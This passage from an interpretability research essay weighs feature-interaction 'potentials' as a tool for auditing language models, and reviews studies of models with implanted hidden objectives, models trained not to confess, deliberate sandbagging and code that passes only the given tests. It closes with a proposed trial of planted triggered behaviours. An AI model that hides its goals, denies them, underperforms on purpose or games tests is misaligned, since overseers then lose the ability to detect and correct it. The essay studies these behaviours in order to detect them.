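The potentials sum to a prediction of the network's output, so an auditor can compare the two on every input and measure the difference. If the potentials omit a rare trigger, their sum will fit well until the trigger appears, and then the network's output will suddenly diverge from it. An auditor who monitors the difference can notice the trigger as soon as it fires, without having found it beforehand. This partly answers the objection that low-order potentials miss rare conditions involving many variables, but if the trigger causes a dangerous action, noticing it as it happens may be too late.

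The potentials also show interactions explicitly, such as the one between the career gap and the graduation date. A single decision often involves few enough interactions to read, as the short lists that SPEX found for long film reviews suggest. But an audit covers thousands of decisions, and someone has to find the pattern across all their lists. A language model could do much of this reading, although the auditing experiments below suggest that such models often overlook relevant evidence.

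An auditor can avoid much of the problem of gauge dependence by stating the reference and comparing predictions instead of individual couplings. The dependence on a learned dictionary is harder to remove, because SAEs trained with different seeds have different features. Using the network's own neurons as variables would avoid this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable, contrary to the common view that they are too complicated to study directly. But Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons of the kind studied there, which form 105 billion pairs.

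I think potentials are most useful to an auditor who already has a suspicion and can query the network. For example, an auditor who suspects that two conditions jointly cause a behaviour can measure their pair potential in four runs. Potentials are much less useful for discovering a hidden aim from scratch or for making claims about all possible inputs.

### What has worked in audits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams of people to investigate a language model with a hidden objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it. The Haiku model with the 47 exploited biases follows the same design. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. In one earlier experiment, automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one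 trained on data that lacked the fabricated documents. The SAE may have helped mainly by letting the auditors search for incriminating documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested a tool that turns activations into text. They trained one copy of the language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewarded descriptions more when the reconstruction was more accurate. In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits and found the habit described in the tool's output as a known bias of reward models.

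With this tool and no training data, the auditor found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts. Without the tool, the success rate was below 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably improve the success rate in any of the conditions tested. Auditors with only the pretraining data, which contained the fabricated documents, did better than auditors with all the training data, because those with all of it mostly searched the data from later stages of training.

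These descriptions can be wrong. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Reconstructions from these descriptions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Removing a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual statements. Potentials have an advantage here because an auditor can test each one by changing its variables. The text tool also takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

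AuditBench compared more tools on more models. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each of the 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models. They trained some on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. An automated auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

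| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated generation of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated control of how replies begin | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and none of them needed access to activations. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. SAEs helped little overall, except with models trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation and trained against confessing with the weaker of the two methods. Adding an SAE there raised the auditor's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though several other tools reached 14 or 15.

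The auditor often failed even when it had relevant evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor could easily fail to use a list of potentials in the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the SAE's output in several stages before the auditor could use it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger auditor might make better use of the same evidence.

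An auditor also has to avoid flagging harmless models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were decoys with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, because they flagged all three decoys and missed one of the underperforming models. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in the activations, correctly identified one underperforming model but also gave false positives because of the decoys' habits.

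Audits of real models also miss serious problems. After its models attacked real computer systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. This is a reason to keep looking for new auditing tools, whether or not potentials prove useful.

The largest interpretability teams have nevertheless moved away from the kind of explanation that potentials offer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team earlier aimed to fully understand networks by "decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these components interact". The team now concentrates on safety work that can produce useful results within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate actual misbehaviour and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. Explaining mechanisms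 completely has proved difficult, while turning activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to use it in monitoring, though not yet as a main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change by Google DeepMind's team in December 2025.

Both teams' decisions reflect years of experience with breaking networks into components, and a random field over SAE features has many of the same difficulties they met. However, neither team tested potentials and found that they failed.

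### A feasible trial

A trial could start with 30 copies of one open language model, 20 with a planted behaviour and ten decoys with harmless habits. In half of the 20, the behaviour would depend on a combination of conditions. For example, a model might recommend a particular supplier only if the user mentions both a hospital and an urgent deadline. The other half would need only one condition. As in AuditBench, the planted behaviours should come from more than one training method, because tools that work on models trained on documents often fail on models trained in other ways.

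All the auditors would have ordinary chat access to the model, an SAE and a tool that writes varied prompts. For any prompt they chose, one group would also see the 20 largest potentials, the reference used, and how well the full list of potentials predicted held-out masks. A second group would get nothing extra. A third would get counts of how often features fire together, because counting did about as well as an Ising model in the comparison by Bhalla and colleagues.

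Every person would have the same time to audit each model, say four hours, and every AI agent would have the same number of tokens. The groups should also have the same number of runs of the audited model, because computing the potentials for one prompt with ProxySPEX can take thousands of runs, which the other groups could use to try more prompts. Each person could audit a model only once, since they would remember the answer, but AI agents could repeat each audit 16 times per condition.

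Each auditor would either submit up to three guesses or conclude that the model is a decoy. A judge who doesn't know which tools the auditor had would count an audit as successful if the auditor named both the behaviour and its trigger in one guess. The organisers would set the main measure in advance. It would be the difference in success rate on the 20 planted models between auditors with potentials and those without. The organisers would also require that potentials not lead auditors to mistake more decoys for planted models.

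Repeated audits of the same model aren't independent, so the comparison should be model by model. If potentials made no difference, one group or the other would do better on at least 15 of the 20 models only about 4% of the time, ignoring ties. The potentials should help most on the ten models with combined conditions. If they helped as much on the other ten, the benefit would probably have little to do with the interactions.
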